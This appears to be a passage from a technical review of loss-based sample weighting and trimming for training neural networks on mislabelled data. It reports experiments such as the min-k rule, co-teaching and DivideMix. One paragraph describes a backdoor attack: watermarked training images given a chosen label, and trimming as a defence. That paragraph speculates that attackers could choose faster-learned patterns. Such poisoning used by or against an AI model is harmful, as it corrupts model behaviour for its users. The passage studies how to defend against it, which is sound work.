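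Trimming can avoid this outcome because it sets some weights to exactly zero. The method in *A Nonconvex Framework for Joint Sparse Sample Weighting and Parameter Estimation* (Nojavan, Moon and Ahn, 2026) can also avoid it. This method optimises the weights together with the model and penalises each weight for differing from 1. With the simplest penalty, γ|1 − weight|, this amounts to truncating each loss at γ.

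### Fixed weights in trained classifiers

Experiments on real networks had already suggested that loss weights have little effect by the end of training. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of each. They weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights clearly changed how many images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs (passes over the training data), most of the weightings gave results indistinguishable from unweighted training. The effect of the weights also faded when they flipped 5% of the labels.

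A short calculation suggests why. For an example that the classifier gets right by a large margin m, the usual classification loss is about e⁻ᵐ. Multiplying it by a weight q gives

q·e⁻ᵐ = e^(−(m − ln q)),

which is the loss of an unweighted example whose margin is smaller by ln q. A weight of 256 is therefore worth only 5.5 units of margin, and once the network separates the training data, the margins keep growing. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, give a formal account of this effect, and the replication project *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) again found that it fades.

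Byrd and Lipton found two ways to make the difference last. A penalty on large parameters restored part of the weights' effect, presumably because it stops the margins from growing. Removing examples from one class, instead of lowering their weight, clearly changed the final classifier. Zhai and colleagues add that a penalty helps only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data. These experiments used fixed weights for whole classes, not weights that depend on the loss. They still imply that anyone using soft weights against outliers should stop early or regularise.

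### Why networks often fit clean labels first

Small-loss selection has to happen before training reaches the final solution, which can fit every label. In the linear model above, 100 steps of size 0.1 on the average of half the squared errors leave an error of 0.4 on each correctly labelled image and 1.6 on each mislabelled one. The model already predicts the true class of the mislabelled images. If the method discards the 200 worst-fitting images at this point and continues training, u rises to 0.995. If it instead waits until step 100,000, the ranking is still correct, but all the errors are below 0.0001, so the remaining images produce almost no gradient and u stays at 0.599.

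The order arises because all 1,000 images contribute to learning u, while only one contributes to each private parameter, so the errors that u can correct shrink about 1,000 times faster than the rest.

Real networks often behave similarly. *ChronoSelect* (2025) credits Devansh Arpit and colleagues with observing that networks learn simple, general patterns from clean data before they fit contradictory labels. In *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (2019), Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak trained a network with 4.8 million parameters on 50,000 MNIST digits. When they corrupted half the labels and stopped early, the network still gave the true label for nearly all the training images. After 200 epochs it had fitted the corrupted labels instead.

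Their theorem concerns inputs that form K tight clusters, each with one true label. The labels are numbers between −1 and 1, and different classes are at least δ apart. The network has a single hidden layer, and gradient descent trains only the weights into that layer. The wrong labels can follow any pattern, but they must make up at most a fraction δ/8 of each cluster. If the clusters are also tight enough and the layer is wide enough, then after at most about K steps (up to a factor for conditioning) the network predicts the correct class for every input near a cluster centre, including the mislabelled training examples.

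The proof depends on how the predictions respond to small changes in the parameters. A few directions of change affect whole clusters at once, and the error relative to the true labels lies mostly along these. The label errors lie mostly along directions that separate neighbouring inputs, and these directions have much less effect on the predictions. If a direction has a tenth of the effect of the strongest one, gradient descent learns it about 100 times more slowly. For 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of airplanes and cars, Li and colleagues found only 10 to 20 directions with more than a tenth of the strongest one's effect. They also prove that fitting two neighbouring inputs with different labels requires moving the parameters a distance of order δ divided by the distance between the inputs, so memorising takes the network much farther from its starting point.

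The limit δ/8 is restrictive. It allows 25% wrong labels for two classes labelled −1 and 1, but only 2.8% for ten classes evenly spaced over the same range. The early network roughly predicts each cluster's average label. Wrong labels shift that average by at most 2ε, so rounding to the nearest class should work up to about δ/4. For ten classes, even that is far below the 50% in the MNIST experiment, so the theorem is more useful for understanding the mechanism than for predicting how much noise a real network tolerates.

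*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) proves more directly that small-loss selection can work. In its model, each input contains a patch of random noise and a signal that determines the true class, and each label flips with a fixed probability below one half. At the end of the first stage of training, a two-layer convolutional network has a loss of at most log 2 on every clean sample and at least log 2 on every mislabelled one, so a single threshold separates them perfectly. In the second stage, the network uses the noise patches to memorise at least a constant fraction of the wrong labels.

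The theorem requires the number of input dimensions to exceed the square of the number of examples by a large factor. The paper's synthetic test, with 100 examples in 2,000 dimensions, does not meet this condition, but the two stages still appeared. They also appeared in a larger network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes with 20% of the labels flipped. The proof that memorisation harms accuracy covers only random label errors and uses test inputs that contain noise patches from the training set. Nobody can compute the end of the first stage in practice, so the paper suggests stopping when validation accuracy peaks.

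### When the order fails

Label errors that depend on the image are harder to detect. *Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization* (2025) measured how well loss separates clean from mislabelled examples on CIFAR-10 with 40% errors of this kind. Even at the best threshold, the F-score (which combines precision and recall) was only 0.49 after 10 epochs and fell to 0.29 after 60. Precision rose from 0.62 to 0.79, but recall, the share of target examples found, fell from 0.41 to 0.18.

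Training can favour wrong labels in its very first steps. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) found that when networks learn to add numbers modulo P, the loss on uniformly random labels initially falls faster than the loss on correct ones, at almost any proportion of noise. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) found the same effect in modular arithmetic and in a three-layer network on MNIST. The MNIST network used the full training set for each step, which repeatedly pushed the parameters towards the same wrong labels. With small random batches the effect weakens or disappears, and even with full batches the clean pattern soon dominates. These results are a reason not to start selecting after only a few steps, but they do not contradict early learning over a longer period.

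### The 2020 tests of the min-k rule

Shah and colleagues tested a batched version of the min-k rule. At each step it computes the loss of each example in a small batch, keeps a preset share of examples with the smallest losses and averages their gradients. On MNIST they trained a two-layer convolutional network on 5,000 images for 80 epochs, with batches of 10. On CIFAR-10 they trained a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on 50,000 images for about 200 epochs, with batches of 16. With directed noise, all the mislabelled images of one class receive the same wrong label, whereas random noise varies the wrong labels. The table gives percentage accuracy on correctly labelled validation images, averaged over five runs for MNIST and three for CIFAR-10.

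| Share of batch kept | MNIST, 40% directed | MNIST, 40% random | CIFAR-10, 30% directed | CIFAR-10, 40% directed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (SGD) | 71.95 | 71.83 | 63.96 | 52.4 |
| 90% | 78.68 | 74.31 | 61.43 | 51.53 |
| 80% | 82.25 | 76.6 | 60.46 | 51.04 |
| 70% | 85.93 | 78.30 | 61.58 | 51.07 |
| 60% | 91.29 | 77.58 | 66.49 | 53.57 |
| 50% | 94.20 | 80.86 | 69.57 | 51.2 |
| SGD on clean samples only | 97.98 | 97.16 | 84.66 | 84.42 |

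On MNIST with 40% directed noise, keeping the half of each batch with the smallest losses recovered most of the lost accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with the same noise, the best setting raised accuracy by 1.2 percentage points out of a possible 32.

The CIFAR-10 failure must come mainly from poor ranking. If every clean sample in a batch of 16 had ranked ahead of every outlier, keeping half the batch would have reduced the share of wrong labels from 40% to about 3%. Plain SGD reached 79.1% accuracy with 10% wrong labels, so good rankings would have given much higher accuracy than 51.2%.

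Mild trimming at 30% noise did worse than no trimming, which is more surprising. With perfect ranking, keeping 90% of each batch would have lowered the share of wrong labels to about 22%. Judging by SGD's results at 20% and 30% noise, accuracy should then have been about 70% instead of 61.43%. It fell short probably because the discarded images were often difficult clean ones, while the network had already memorised many outliers. Heavier trimming also lowered accuracy when there was little noise to remove. With 10% directed noise on MNIST, keeping half of each batch gave 94.54%, compared with 96.76% for SGD.

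These results measure accuracy and do not show which minima exist. Shah and colleagues also found that the min-k rule typically ended with a higher training loss and a lower test loss than SGD. This suggests less memorisation but does not show that the network reached a good minimum of the surrogate.

### Why wrong labels that agree are harder

Under directed noise the outliers form a cluster, and the two-centre analysis still applies. Suppose a network can distinguish images only by class, and treats all the classes alike. With 40% directed noise, ordinary training gives the true class a probability of 0.6 and the wrong label shared by the outliers 0.4. The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the recorded label, so it is 0.51 for clean samples and 0.92 for outliers. If the wrong labels are instead spread evenly over nine other classes, each has a probability of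 only 0.044 and the outliers' loss is 3.1. The smaller gap under directed noise makes ranking errors much more likely.

The min-k rule can also have a bad minimum in this model. If the network predicts the common wrong label, the rule with k = 2 selects a wrong label in 64% of steps, which is enough to maintain that prediction. With random noise, the network can keep predicting one particular wrong label only when k is at least 16. A brief period of ordinary training avoids the problem as long as correct labels outnumber each wrong label.

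The MNIST results in the table show the opposite pattern, with the min-k rule ending at 80.86% accuracy under random noise and 94.20% under directed noise. Shah and colleagues describe directed noise as the stronger corruption and do not explain the reversal. In Shen and Sanghavi's 2018 experiments, ordinary training on MNIST with 30% wrong labels followed the expected order, reaching 80.74% accuracy when the errors were consistent and 91.18% when they were random.

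The distinction also matters for bounded classification losses. Talak and colleagues cite earlier work on the loss 1 − p, where p is the probability that the network gives the recorded label. If a share ε of labels changes at random to one of the other K − 1 classes, the expected loss is

(1 − εK/(K − 1))·(1 − p_true) + ε,

where p_true is the probability of the true class. The best prediction is therefore still the true class as long as ε is below 1 − 1/K, or 90% for ten classes. With directed noise the limit falls to one half. This is a result about the best possible prediction on unlimited data. A network that memorises its training set also makes 1 − p zero for every wrong label.

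### Ranking the whole dataset and starting again

Shen and Sanghavi applied the keep-and-refit algorithm to neural networks, training a freshly initialised network in each round, which discards what the previous network memorised. On CIFAR-10 they used early stopping in the first four rounds and trained fully in the next four. They set the share of examples to keep five percentage points below the true share of clean examples.

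| CIFAR-10 labels | Ordinary training | Iterative trimming | Clean samples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% wrong, same wrong label per class | 62.03 | 81.01 | 90.14 |
| 30% wrong, same wrong label per class | 73.47 | 87.08 | 90.72 |
| 50% wrong at random | 64.74 | 82.51 | 89.26 |
| 30% wrong at random | 73.60 | 88.23 | 90.72 |

These gains are far larger than those of the min-k rule on the same dataset. The networks and training schedules differed, so the comparison isn't exact, but it supports ranking all the examples and retraining from scratch. This approach requires eight rounds of training and some knowledge of the outlier fraction. On MNIST with 70% random errors, keeping 25% of the data raised accuracy from 80.87% to 84.54%, while keeping only 15% lowered it to 68.00%.

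The method also worked when the inputs were wrong. In a backdoor attack, someone adds a watermark to a few training images and gives them a chosen label, so that the trained network assigns this label to any watermarked image. Shen and Sanghavi replaced 5% of one class with such images. Networks trained normally gave the attacker's label to 96% to 98% of watermarked test images. Trimming 2% of the data in each round reduced this to between 0.1% and 1.3% and hardly changed accuracy on normal images. Trimming worked poorly without early stopping, which suggests that these networks learned the watermark later than the ordinary features. An attacker could presumably choose a pattern that networks learn sooner.

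### Selection errors that reinforce themselves

If a method selects an outlier by mistake, the resulting step lowers that outlier's loss and makes the method more likely to select it again. In the linear model with private features, a step on one image changes that image's prediction twice as much as any other image's. In a larger network that easily memorises individual examples, the difference can be much greater.

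Co-teaching, which Bo Han and colleagues introduced in 2018, tries to interrupt this feedback with two networks. Each network picks the small-loss examples from a batch, and the other network trains on them. If one network has memorised an outlier by chance, the other probably hasn't, so it tends to leave that outlier out of the examples it passes back. The method keeps every example at first, then gradually lowers the share it keeps to the estimated share of clean examples.

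In the two-centre example with equal curvatures, suppose one learner starts at the clean centre and the other at the outliers' centre, and each trains on the examples that the other selects by the min-k rule. At first they move towards each other. If outliers are a minority, the learner from the outliers' centre crosses the ridge first, for any k. Both then select mainly clean samples and end at the good minimum. But if both start in the bad basin, they stay there, because each passes the other mainly outliers. This exchange helps against errors that the networks do not share, but wrong labels that agree with each other are likely to mislead both.

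DivideMix, from Junnan Li, Richard Socher and Steven Hoi in 2020, also uses two networks but needs no preset share. After a period of ordinary training, it fits a mixture of two bell curves to the losses and computes the probability that each example belongs to the curve with the lower mean. It keeps the labels of the likely clean examples and treats the rest as unlabelled images, so a correctly labelled image that it rejects still contributes to training. The division is less accurate when the clean and corrupted losses overlap. In CIFAR-10 experiments by Li and colleagues, the two sets of losses were nearly separate after early stopping with 30% of the labels corrupted, but they overlapped with 50%.

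Selecting within batches also causes errors. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) points out that keeping a fixed share of every batch assumes the same proportion of wrong labels in each. With 40% noise, that proportion has a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points in batches of 10 and 4 points in batches of 128. Ranking the whole dataset avoids this problem but requires at least one extra pass per epoch. As a compromise, the paper sets one threshold for each epoch and applies it within batches.

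### The cost to rare and difficult examples

A rare class can have large losses simply because the network has seen few examples of it. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) tested this on DermaMNIST, a collection of skin images with one dominant class, after adding 20% image-dependent label errors. Co-teaching kept nearly all the clean images of the dominant class. But in two minority classes, the clean images had larger losses than most of the mislabelled images in the dataset. Small-loss selection then removes correct examples from classes that already have few, which makes their losses even larger.

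Overall accuracy can hide this damage because most of the test images come from the dominant class, so anyone using small-loss selection should check accuracy for each class. Selecting a fixed share within each class would keep some rare examples, but it cannot help if the mislabelled examples in that class have smaller losses than the correctly labelled ones.

Raising the loss threshold keeps more correctly labelled examples but also admits more mislabelled ones. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* instead applies a second test to the rejected examples, based on how the network's confidence changes during training. In its experiments, this recovered more correct labels while maintaining precision.

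### Language models

Researchers who reweight the training data of language models often favour large losses. *DataFlex* (2026) describes a method by Sow and colleagues that gives higher-loss samples more weight and reports faster convergence and better overall performance. Preference training teaches a model which of two answers people prefer. For this kind of training, *Plug-and-Play Training Framework for Preference Optimization* (2024) samples many answers to each question and gives more weight to the pairs that the model handles badly. For some questions, the model repeatedly gave the same incorrect answer. A mislabelled question could produce the same pattern, so such a method may emphasise label errors as well as real weaknesses.

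The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) says that reweighting can emphasise difficult samples to improve performance and reduce the influence of noisy or poisoned ones to improve reliability. *ToReMi* (2025), which adjusts weights by topic during pretraining, notes that a high loss can indicate either a challenging sample or a noisy one. The current loss alone therefore cannot serve both purposes.

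Some methods favour small losses for reasons other than removing outliers. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) weights each domain of the pretraining data, such as mathematics, in inverse proportion to the square root of its average loss, so a domain with four times the loss gets half the weight. In a test on 30 billion tokens (short pieces of text), with seven parts general knowledge to one part mathematics, this raised scores over equal weights by 0.84 points on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and by 12.13 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. This is good evidence that balancing domains helps, but the experiment did not test outliers, and a weight for a whole domain cannot remove individual bad examples. *Upweighting easy samples in fine-tuning mitigates forgetting* (2025), co-written by Sujay Sanghavi, a co-author of the min-k rule, favours easy samples to preserve what a model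 learned before.

Evidence on wrong labels themselves comes from reinforcement learning in which a model is rewarded when its answer matches a reference answer. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) trained language models with some incorrect reference answers. Early in training, accuracy rose about as fast on the affected questions as on the others, even though the reward there favoured a wrong answer. Later, accuracy on the affected questions fell behind. The paper attributes the early gains to shared parameters, through which training on correctly labelled questions also improves answers to the rest. Its theorem assumes that the model initially gives the true answer a higher probability than the incorrect reference, so the result may not extend to questions where the incorrect reference is already more probable.
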